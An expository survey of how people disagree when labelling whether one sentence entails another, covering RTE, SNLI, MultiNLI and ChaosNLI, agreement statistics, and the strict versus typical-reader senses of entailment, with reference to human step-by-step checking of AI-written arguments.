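# Disagreement and ambiguity in human judgments of whether one sentence entails another

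## Premises, hypotheses and how human labels are collected

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reader assumes that one sentence, the premise, is true and judges how far it supports the other, the hypothesis. Researchers in language technology use the task to test how well computer programs understand text. They score the programs against people's answers, which often differ. The builders of the test sets mostly saw these differences as a nuisance to remove before testing. The differences matter more under a proposal for supervising AI systems in which people check an AI's written argument one inference at a time and developers rely on their verdicts.

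The task has an older name, recognizing textual entailment (RTE). Poliak (2020) observes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that many papers treat the two names as synonyms.

### The three labels

Annotators, the people who supply the answers, usually choose among three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the premise rules it out) and neutral (neither). In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) instead used a sliding scale whose two ends and middle correspond to these labels. They gave annotators an easy example for each of the three points, all with the premise "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water."

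| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman is outside. | Entailment | Someone on a beach is outside. |
| The woman is in her living room. | Contradiction | She cannot be in both places. |
| The woman has brown hair. | Neutral | The premise gives no information about her hair. |

Entailment runs in one direction. Being on a beach entails being outside, but not the reverse. A neutral hypothesis can still be true. For example, the woman may well have brown hair.

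The first RTE datasets had only two labels, entailed and not entailed, so contradictions and neutral pairs shared one category. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, describe a pilot that separated them by using the labels "yes", "no" and "unknown". The fourth and fifth challenges made this split part of the main task, according to the textbook chapter *Recognizing Textual Entailment*. The chapter defines a pair as a contradiction if a human reader would say that the events in the hypothesis are highly unlikely, though not necessarily impossible, given those in the premise. Similarly, entailment in most of these datasets means that a typical reader would draw the inference, even if logic doesn't guarantee it. Linguists disputed this choice from the start.

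### Experts, then crowds

PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first RTE challenge in 2005. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini describe the labelling in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Annotators collected pairs of short texts like those that search engines, translation programs and other practical systems handle. Whoever created a pair judged it first, and then a second judge saw the two texts without their original context and judged the pair too. The two agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them reviewed the remainder and removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial.

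About a third of the pairs were removed before the dataset was published, leaving 1,367. Three other research groups later judged some or all of these, and each agreed with the official labels on 91% to 96% of the pairs it judged. Much of the gap between these figures and 80% is probably due to the filtering, which removed the pairs most likely to divide people.

The early datasets were small enough for specialists to label by hand. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the annotators of the second challenge as researchers in the field. For the third challenge, Giampiccolo and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. They removed 19.2% of the test pairs because of disagreement, then 9.4% of the rest as controversial, too difficult or too similar to other pairs. The disputed hypotheses tended to be more specific than their premises, or to state as fact what the premise gave only as somebody's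 opinion. At least one pair of the second kind stayed in the development set. In its premise, opponents of seal hunting say the practice endangers the species. The hypothesis is "Hunting endangers seal species", and the official label is "yes".

Programs that learn from examples needed far more data than specialists could produce. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, therefore turned to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The result was the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. Around 2,500 workers contributed. Each saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these models:

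- definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

In this procedure, the label is set before anyone judges the pair. A worker who sets out to write a definitely true caption produces a pair labeled as entailment, and about 90% of SNLI pairs have only the label their writer intended. For the remaining pairs, about 57,000, Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels each from a group of about 30 trusted workers. The majority disagreed with the writer's label in 6.8% of these pairs, and no label won a majority in another 2.0%. If the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, about one in eleven has a label that a majority of five annotators would not have chosen.

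SNLI consists entirely of descriptions of visible scenes. To cover more kinds of English, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. They took the premises from ten genres, among them fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. A group of 387 annotators wrote the hypotheses and did the relabelling, again with four extra labels for each development and test pair. To encourage care, the researchers labelled one percent of those pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs. (The bonus rewards careful reading. It also rewards a good guess at what the researchers would say.)

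All five labels matched for almost the same share of checked pairs in the two collections, 58.3% in SNLI and 58.2% in MultiNLI. So even with simple captions and deliberately clear-cut instructions, at least one of the five labels differed on about four pairs in ten.

### Majority voting

Both crowd datasets settle disagreement by vote. If at least three of the five annotators choose the same label, it becomes the pair's "gold label", the answer treated as correct when researchers score a program. If no label gets three votes, the pair stays in the published files, but researchers leave it out of standard evaluations.

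One SNLI pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and it counts as much in scoring as a label that all five annotators chose.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that taking a majority vote, like averaging scores on a scale, assumes a single true answer that several noisy ratings can approximate. In the umbrella case, the vote removes errors if the dissenters misread a word or clicked the wrong button, but it discards information about how people read the sentences if the dissenters understood them differently and defensibly. Five labels on one pair are too few to tell these cases apart. The RTE organisers' habit of discarding disputed pairs loses the same information, and it also leaves a test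 set that is easier to agree on than the material it came from.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the usual correction. Let A₀ be the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

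κ = (A₀ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

The denominator is the maximum amount by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement did exceed it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs "follows" or "does not follow", each using both labels equally often, and agree on 80. If they were guessing independently, both would say "follows" on a quarter of the pairs and "does not follow" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The PASCAL organisers also reported 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.6 for the first RTE challenge. For the third, Giampiccolo and colleagues reported 87.8% agreement and an average kappa of 0.75.

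Kappa depends on the number of labels. With three equally common labels, chance agreement drops to one third, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.7. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.7, which suggests that its crowd workers agreed with one another about as often as the two judges in 2005 did before any filtering. By label, kappa in SNLI was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

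Lopsided data have a stronger effect. Artstein and Poesio give a case in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who guess in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The same problem arises when people check arguments that are mostly sound, because checkers who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they haven't read the arguments.

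Cohen's kappa, used in the worked example, compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Fleiss's kappa, which Bowman and colleagues used, handles larger panels by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. In the umbrella example, only the three who chose neutral agree with each other, so three of the ten pairs agree, a low rate of 0.3 that the gold label does not show.

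In real annotation projects, some workers label thousands of items and others a handful. Krippendorff's alpha can still be used, because it accepts any number of annotators and does not require each of them to label every item. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The paper's worked example has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible values missing. The calculation excludes an item with a single label, because there is nothing to compare it with, and the remaining items give an alpha of 0.743.

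Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. For instance, an analyst might count a split between entailment and contradiction as larger than one between entailment and neutral. On Krippendorff's example data, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.849 when the values are treated as points on a numerical scale, because most of the observers who differed were only one point apart. Since the same answers can produce different alphas, an alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which distances between labels the analyst chose.

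High agreement among annotators does not show that their labels are right. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to the same event who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Annotators can likewise all be misled by the same fallacy.

### From sentence pairs to written proofs

An argument in ordinary prose is a series of such inferences. Here is an example: "No ferry sailed to the island on Tuesday, and the ferry is the only way to get there. So nobody reached the island on Tuesday. So the inspector did not reach the island on Tuesday." Drawn as a tree, this argument has two premises, an intermediate conclusion and a final conclusion.

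```
No ferry sailed to the        The ferry is the only way
island on Tuesday.            to reach the island.
            \                    /
             \                  /
        Nobody reached the island on Tuesday.
                      |
        The inspector did not reach the
        island on Tuesday.
```

Each join in the drawing is a step, an inference from earlier sentences to a new one. At each step, whoever checks the argument has to judge whether those earlier sentences entail the new one. At the first join, the checker takes both premises together and asks whether the intermediate conclusion follows. At the second, the checker uses the intermediate conclusion as the premise.

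*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 entailment trees that expert annotators constructed to explain the answers to questions. The trees average 6.6 sentences and 2.7 steps. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) calls the given premises leaves, the intermediate conclusions internal nodes and the final conclusion the root.

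A step's validity does not depend on whether its premises are true. The system in *Entailer* (2022) computes one score for the truth of a sentence and another for whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. If the island has an airstrip, the second premise of the ferry argument is false, but the intermediate conclusion still follows from the premises as written. A checker who rejects the step because of the airstrip has judged whether the premise is true rather than whether the conclusion follows, and a "no" on a form does not show which of the two the checker judged.

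AI developers have a practical reason to want checks of this kind. They use human judgments as an oversight signal, to help train a system or decide whether to trust its output. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People may lack the time or expertise to judge a long technical answer, and may then reward one that merely looks good. A single step is much easier to check, because the checker only has to decide whether one sentence follows from a few others and can ignore the rest of the argument. The developer therefore has the AI system, called the prover, write out its reasoning, and gives the steps to human checkers. If the starting premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is also true, even if no one person could have judged the whole argument.

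Computer programs already check proofs this way in formal languages, where fixed rules determine whether a line follows. Ordinary English has no such rules, so the verdict depends on how the checker reads the step. The plan therefore works only if different checkers would reach the same verdict on a step. One checker may accept the first step of the ferry argument at once, while another may object that a boat could leave late on Monday and land on Tuesday. Neither has been careless, and a developer who asks only one of them will record a "yes" or a "no" without learning that the other would have disagreed.

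## Strict entailment and what a typical reader would infer

The two checkers who disagree about the ferry argument could both be right, because "follows" has a strict sense and a looser one. The objector uses the strict sense and looks for any situation in which no ferry sailed on Tuesday but somebody still reached the island that day. The other checker uses the looser sense and draws the conclusion most readers would draw. If the form's only question is "does this follow?", each checker has to pick a sense.

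### The two definitions

The strict sense comes from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with the tools of logic. A premise strictly entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. Write S(P) for the set of possible situations in which a sentence P is true. Then

P entails H exactly when S(P) ⊆ S(H).

A single situation inside S(P) but outside S(H), even an unlikely one, refutes the claim that P entails H. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, a review of the logical and philosophical issues, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) count a situation as possible even if it breaks the laws of physics, as long as it involves no logical impossibility.

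The first RTE challenge adopted the looser sense. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines one text as entailing another if, "typically", a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is "most likely true". The definition assumes an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge. The paper also quotes the strict definition, but departs from it because practical systems, such as those that answer questions from news stories, need highly plausible inferences even when they aren't certain.

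Dagan and colleagues told annotators that the text must in principle entail the whole hypothesis, but also that they should mark very probable inferences as true. For example, one text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues concede that he could have been badly wounded in 1993 and died in 1994, but the official label is still "true". The instructions also told annotators to avoid pairs whose inference was possible but not clearly very probable, so the dataset contains few cases in which the meaning of "most likely" would matter.

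The looser definition is hedged by "most likely", which concerns how confident a reader must be, and "typically", which concerns how many readers must be that confident. More precisely, H follows from P if at least a share s of readers would give H a probability of at least c after reading P. The definition leaves s, c and the choice of readers unspecified. An annotator who requires 80% confidence and one who requires 99% will label some pairs differently even if they understand every word the same way. Even so, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still gave the looser wording as the standard definition.

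### Four inferences under both standards

The following pairs come from *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005), in which three linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) critiqued the first challenge.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict entailment? | Would a typical reader infer it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some soldiers were killed. | Not all soldiers were killed. | No | Probably |
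| I had the time to read your paper. | I read your paper. | No | Probably |
| Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right. | Bush was right. | Depends on the theory of presupposition | Yes |
| Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain. | Green cards are now difficult to obtain. | No | Open to dispute |

The sentence about the soldiers is true even if every one of them died, so the inference that not all of them died fails under the strict standard. Readers draw it anyway because they expect a cooperative author to say as much as she knows, and an author who knew that all had died would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference a conversational implicature. The author can cancel it without contradicting herself by adding, "In fact we fear that all of them are dead." She would contradict herself if she added that no soldier had died, because the first sentence strictly entails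 that at least one did. A checker can test any step the same way, by adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and seeing whether the result is contradictory or only surprising.

An example in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006) works the same way. A student asks her professor whether he had the time to read her paper, and he says yes although he hasn't read it. He can still add that he decided to play tennis instead. His answer can be both literally true and very misleading. A reader who applies the looser standard to such an answer ends up with a false belief, although nobody has told her anything false.

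The sentence about Kerry is harder. The clause after "realize" is presented as true even when the verb is negated, so a writer who says either "Kerry realized that Bush was right" or "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" is committed to Bush having been right. Most linguists call this a presupposition, while Zaenen and colleagues prefer "conventional implicature". The effect depends on both the word and the construction. Nairn and colleagues compare "forget that" with "forget to". "Ed forgot that the door was closed" and "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" both imply that the door was closed. But "Ed forgot to close the door" implies that he didn't close it, and "Ed did not forget to close the door" implies that he did.

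Whether the Kerry sentence strictly entails that Bush was right depends on how presupposition is treated. If a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false, the Kerry sentence is true only if Bush was right, and the entailment holds. If presupposed material instead lies outside what makes a sentence true, which Zaenen and colleagues describe as the traditional view of conventional implicature, the sentence could be true even if Bush was wrong, and the entailment fails. Nairn and colleagues remark that linguists have no common view of how to construe presupposition in theory, so two trained annotators can apply an exact definition carefully and give opposite labels.

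*Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) offers some evidence from a dataset that linguists built around verbs of this sort. Non-experts' labels matched the linguists' with a kappa of only 0.61 to 0.65, and their errors showed no pattern. The paper concludes that the task needs specialised knowledge and enough time. It also suggests that annotators' theoretical beliefs and research specialties may themselves lower agreement, which would mean that training doesn't remove every difference. One of its hard cases is the question "How do you know he bought, Gosia?" with the hypothesis "He bought." "Know" normally presupposes what follows it, but the linguists chose neutral. (People do ask "how do you know?" when they doubt the thing in question.)

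The green-card pair was in the first challenge's development set, with slightly different wording and the label "true". Zaenen and colleagues call the label a plain error, since something that is becoming more difficult can still be easy. They are right by the strict standard. But the organisers kept only pairs on which two annotators agreed, so at least two people had accepted the inference. Someone who says a document is getting harder to get often means that it is already hard to get, and many readers may understand it that way. Under the looser definition, only a survey of readers could settle whether the label is wrong.

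### How implicatures produce conflicting labels

Attentive annotators choosing among entailment, neutral and contradiction can label the same pair of sentences differently because of a single implicature. In an example from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), the premise is that some of the most authentic papyrus is for sale at the Pharaonic Village, and the hypothesis is that authentic papyrus is for sale only there. An annotator who reads "some" as "some but not all" takes the hypothesis to be false and chooses contradiction. One who ignores the implicature and takes "some" to mean all of it chooses entailment. Strictly, the premise leaves both possibilities open, so the label should be neutral.

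The typical-reader standard usually accepts more inferences than strict entailment does, but not always. The guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge, which Korman and colleagues discuss, include the premise that 30 people were killed in a train accident near London and the hypothesis that 27 people died in a train accident. This inference is strictly valid if "27" means "at least 27". Under the guidelines, however, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, presumably because readers take "27" to mean exactly 27. Typical readers accept some strictly invalid inferences because they treat the premise's implicatures as part of its meaning, and they reject some valid ones because they do the same with the hypothesis.

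One remedy is to give the looser inferences a separate label. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) divides entailments into explicit ones and implied ones, which a reader can reasonably infer but only with a mental step that draws on shared context. Six experts in NLI checked the labels, and at least two of three annotators agreed with the existing label for 96% of explicit entailments, 94% of implied entailments, 94% of neutral pairs and 90% of contradictions.

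These figures suggest that experts can tell implied from explicit entailment when the instructions focus on the difference. They are weaker evidence about individual annotators, because a two-thirds vote hides single dissents. If each annotator independently agreed with the given label 85% of the time, at least two of three would agree with it on about 94% of pairs. A developer who relied on one such annotator per step would find that the annotator disagreed with the label on roughly one step in seven.

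### The dispute of 2005 and 2006

Zaenen and colleagues wanted to test understanding of language apart from knowledge of the world, an aim they also attributed to the RTE organisers. They assumed a trustworthy author and found that her words commit her to three kinds of things, namely what her assertions entail, what she conventionally implicates, and what she conversationally implicates. They also allowed a little common knowledge, such as the calendar and the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, though how much a reader may add was in dispute.

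So they would let annotators accept more than strict entailments. In a task that shows a single sentence without context, they were willing to count "Not all soldiers were killed" as a fair inference from "Some soldiers were killed", unless the sentence itself cancelled it. They thought a more developed task should distinguish such inferences from the other two kinds. They objected that the official labels included inferences to which nothing in the text committed the author. In one pair, the text was about hippos often coming into conflict with people, and the conclusion was that a hippopotamus had attacked a human, although a conflict need not be an attack. In another, the text reported a statement, said to be al Qaida's, claiming that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh, and the conclusion was that a U.S. citizen working there had been kidnapped. Even a trustworthy author does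 not vouch for a claim by reporting it.

They proposed to supplement the newspaper pairs with pairs that researchers would write to test particular relations, and they answered two objections in advance. The first was that a program with enough data would learn the distinctions without anyone defining them. They doubted this would happen soon, because the distinctions are subtle and not marked by grammar. For example, "Ames was a clever spy" entails that he was a spy, but "Ames was an alleged spy" doesn't, even though it has the same structure. The second objection was that made-up sentences are artificial. They replied that any separation of linguistic knowledge from world knowledge is artificial too, and that nobody would solve the problem without dividing it into manageable parts.

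Christopher Manning, a computational linguist, took the opposite side in 2006. He thought that annotation should come naturally to untrained people, and that researchers should model the inferences people make instead of prescribing which ones are permissible. *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment* (Garoufi, 2007) reports that Manning shared the worry about practical usefulness but expected that restricting a natural task would make the problem worse. He concluded that artificially constructed text could undermine both the usefulness of the resulting systems and the scientific goals of the challenge.

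Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered him the same year. By Garoufi's account, they argued for using both natural text, for realism, and laboratory sentences, to isolate core phenomena. Their example was an evaluation they had helped design for AQUAINT, an American research programme on question answering for intelligence work, in which annotators could answer true, false or unknown. The PARC group later applied a version of its distinction. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes the system the group entered in the third RTE challenge. The group ran it once with a strict test for entailment and once with a looser one.

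Much of the disagreement depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to predict what ordinary users will infer from a text, then ordinary users decide what is correct, and a linguist who calls the majority's answer an error is applying a different standard. If the labels are meant to certify that a conclusion can safely be used in further reasoning, the majority can be wrong. Labels on the steps of an argument have the second purpose, which favours the linguists. Manning's point about naturalness still matters, however, because the checkers are human readers, and a rule that tells them to ignore what a sentence plainly suggests is useful only if they can follow it.

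### Where each standard goes wrong

The strict standard rejects much everyday reasoning. Under it, "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail "There are Algerians in France", because, as Korman and colleagues point out, Paris could become part of another country. Adding the premise that Paris is in France easily repairs this inference. The inference about the cardinal's death is harder to repair, since the added premise would have to rule out every delayed death, and a checker who insists on such a premise will obstruct nearly every argument about events.

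The opposite fault follows directly from the definition. If H is true in every possible situation, S(H) contains every possible situation, so S(P) is a subset of it for any P. "Oswego is the capital of New York" therefore strictly entails that El Paso either is or isn't the capital of Texas. A contradictory premise entails every hypothesis, because its S(P) is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set.

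This matters in mathematics, where theorems are usually taken to be true in every possible situation, so any premise strictly entails them. "Seven is odd, so every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way" is a strictly valid step, but it wouldn't convince anyone of the theorem. One fix that Korman and colleagues consider is to require that the derivation use the premises. This rules out the sentence about El Paso, but it still allows a jump from a list of axioms to a theorem that takes a hundred intermediate steps to derive. A useful step has to be valid and short enough for the checker to see that it is valid, and strict entailment guarantees only validity.

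The typical-reader standard gives the right result for the leap from axioms to theorem, since a typical reader of the axioms would not infer the theorem. Korman and colleagues find other problems with the standard. Hardly anyone who reads "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" would infer that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, because the thought would never occur to them, yet the inference is a good one. Nearly everyone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets would infer that he most likely lost, although the text leaves open who won.

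Their own definition replaces "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring", drops "most likely", and specifies the readers. P entails H relative to a group G if a member of G who read P would typically be justified in inferring H. The group matters because people know different things. A chemist can go from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" to the same statement with the formula in place of the name, but most other people can't. Under this definition, counting annotators' answers is not enough to establish entailment, because a survey can show what readers infer, but the majority may be mistaken about whether the inference is justified.

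The raffle also shows that individually plausible inferences can together produce a contradiction. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket and one ticket must win. For each entrant, "this person lost" is most likely true, so a checker using the looser standard could approve all million inferences. Together they imply that nobody won, which contradicts the premise. Strict entailment avoids this because if S(A) lies within S(B) and S(B) within S(C), then S(A) lies within S(C), and the same holds for a chain of any length.

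Added context can overturn what a typical reader would infer, but not a strict entailment. Adding a premise can only shrink the set of situations in which all the premises are true, so whatever they strictly entailed before, they still entail. A typical reader's inference may not survive the addition. For example, "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that others survived, but it no longer does once the author adds that she fears all are dead. Two checkers applying the looser standard may therefore disagree because one saw a step in isolation and accepted it, while the other had read the preceding paragraph and rejected it.

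### One scale or two kinds of judgment

Telling checkers to use the strict standard helps only if the instruction changes how they judge. Psychologists have studied this by giving people the same arguments under different instructions. People judge either whether the conclusion necessarily follows from the premises (deduction instructions) or whether the premises make it plausible (induction instructions).

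There are two main accounts of what people do. On the first, everyone places arguments on a single scale of strength, and the word "necessarily" merely raises the bar for a yes. On the second, people can assess an argument in two different ways, and the instructions determine which way they use. The accounts disagree about rankings. Compare these two arguments:

- If Jill drops the glass, it will float. Jill drops the glass. So it floats.
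- Jill drops the glass on a stone floor. So it breaks.

The first argument's conclusion follows strictly from its premises, although the premises are absurd. The second argument's conclusion is probable given its premises, but they don't entail it. If people judge both arguments on a single scale, and their ratings are equally noisy across arguments, the higher-ranked argument should be accepted more often wherever the threshold for acceptance is set. The ranking could reverse only if people had a second way of judging.

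Lance Rips looked for such reversals in *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), in which participants evaluated the same arguments for deductive correctness and for inductive strength. The effect of the instructions depended on the type of argument. In some conditions, people judged one argument deductively correct more often than another, but judged the second inductively strong more often than the first. This pattern is hard to explain if people rate arguments on a single scale and the instructions only change the threshold for acceptance.

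Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, tested the single-scale account in two experiments with a method adapted from Rips. Two groups received the same written arguments, one with deduction instructions and the other with induction instructions. The analysis came from signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of item from how readily they say yes. Let h be the share of valid arguments that people accept and f the share of invalid ones. Sensitivity is

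d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

Suppose one group accepts 93% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones. Its sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the z-values of these two shares, about 1.5. If a second group uses the same scale and differs only in being stricter, both shares fall, say to 69% and 16%, but d′ is still about 1.5. Heit and Rotello found that d′ was higher under deduction instructions, which asked about necessity. Greater strictness alone would not explain why people given these instructions distinguished valid from invalid arguments better.

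The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than a reversal, because it could also arise on a single scale if the induction instructions made people's ratings noisier. Still, the two results together count against treating strict labels as loose labels with a higher cut-off. A developer who wants to learn whether people think a step is valid has to ask them that question. Filtering "most likely true" judgments to keep only the pairs that nearly every annotator accepted would still favour plausible conclusions over implausible ones that strictly follow.

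## Whether disagreement is error or a stable difference between readers

Checkers who use the same standard can still disagree about a step. As with the umbrella pair, a majority vote works well if the dissenters made a mistake, but if they understood the sentences differently, asking more people will only measure the split more precisely.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose fifty people read a premise and hypothesis pair and rate the hypothesis, given the premise, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". If there is one right answer and people miss it by random amounts, their ratings should form a single peak around it, with a wider peak for harder pairs. If readers understand the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two peaks, and ratings from fifty new people should peak in the same places.

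The test can fail in two ways. A systematic mistake, such as a third of readers overlooking the same "not", produces a second peak that reappears in every new group. Two different readings may also lead to similar ratings, which merge into one peak. So it also matters whether people stand by their answers when they look at the pair again.

### Fifty ratings per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked for second peaks in the distribution of crowd workers' ratings. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and had 50 people rate each pair with a slider. They then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings, and any pair left with fewer than 15 ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings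 to a common mean and spread, because some people use the whole slider and others only the middle.

For each pair they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, or Gaussian. The other was a mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + wₖN(x; μₖ, σₖ²).

Here N(x; μ, σ²) is a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², and each weight w is the share of ratings that belongs to that curve. The fitting procedure set the number of curves, which could be one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then calculated the probability of the ten ratings they had set aside under each model. Those ratings came from other people, so a second peak that only reflected who happened to be in the first group would have made the predictions worse.

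For most pairs, one peak described the ratings well and the mixture had no advantage. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. In 20% of pairs, the mixture's second curve had a weight above 0.2, and pairs rarely had more than two sizeable curves. In one pair with two peaks, the judgment depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. In another, it depended on whether "confess that" presents what follows as a fact.

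The 20% figure is rough, and it doesn't give the rate in ordinary text because the researchers sampled evenly across datasets and balanced the expected labels. A second curve can also come from lopsided ratings. A slider stops at its ends, so ratings of an obvious entailment bunch up at the right with a tail to the left. Two bell curves may fit that shape better than one even if everyone read the pair the same way.

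A developer can't assume that the other 80% of pairs will get consistent labels either. A pair's ratings may form a single wide peak that spans the point where people switch from "no" to "yes". Raters who differ only by small random amounts would then give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. In that case, the split comes from forcing a choice, which a finer scale would reveal.

### Adding context

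People may disagree only because two sentences without context leave gaps that each reader fills differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia, making each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with a related word. They collected ratings for the two words alone, for the two sentences, and for the hypothesis with the whole paragraph around the premise.

Disagreement rose as raters saw more text. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" largely agreed that the first may or may not imply the second. Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group of raters moved to contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that isolated words bring to mind standard meanings that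 everyone shares, while a paragraph gives readers more material to draw their own conclusions from.

They call the experiment exploratory because a paragraph also takes more effort to read. Tired or inattentive raters give more scattered answers, so the variance could rise without any new difference in interpretation. Scatter should widen a peak but not split it in two, so the researchers also measured how much better the mixture predicted the held-out ratings than the single curve did. That advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. The evidence for competing interpretations therefore comes from the move from words to sentences, and effort alone might explain the extra variance with paragraphs. Still, there was no sign that paragraphs made readers agree more.

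A more recent experiment compared SNLI's captions with the photographs they describe. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five annotators judge 225 hypotheses from the caption and later from the photograph. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same label, 1 if two labels tie, and about 1.58 if three do.

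Average entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual pairs moved in both directions: disagreement fell on 63 and rose on 85. A picture can settle a question that the caption left open, but it can also raise new ones. (All 225 pairs carried the label neutral in SNLI, and the researchers chose them partly by how earlier annotators had labelled the photographs, so other material might behave differently.)

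The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their average was about 4.7 on pairs that split them three to two and 5.4 on unanimous pairs. So most of them did not think they were guessing, though confident people can be wrong. The small gap also means that asking checkers how sure they are would give a developer only a weak signal of which steps are disputed.

### A hundred labels per pair

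Slider ratings can show peaks in people's judgments, but most NLI data consist of labels. With labels, researchers can test whether a second group of people divides in the same proportions as the first. To do this, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, which they report in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes 1,532 items from a different task, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations.

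Two of the SNLI pairs show what the extra labels add. In the first, the premise is that a woman wearing headphones is sitting on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. In the second, the premise is that a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it.

| Pair | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
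| Headphones | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| Parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

Both pairs have the same original labels. With 100 labels, the first pair has a near-consensus against the original majority, and the second has an even split. Overall, the new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

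Nie and colleagues then gave 200 pairs from each source to 100 new annotators. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. Their label proportions were also close. The average Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI, about what one would expect from two random samples of 100 people from the same population. A guess that gave every label an equal share had distances of 0.38 and 0.30.

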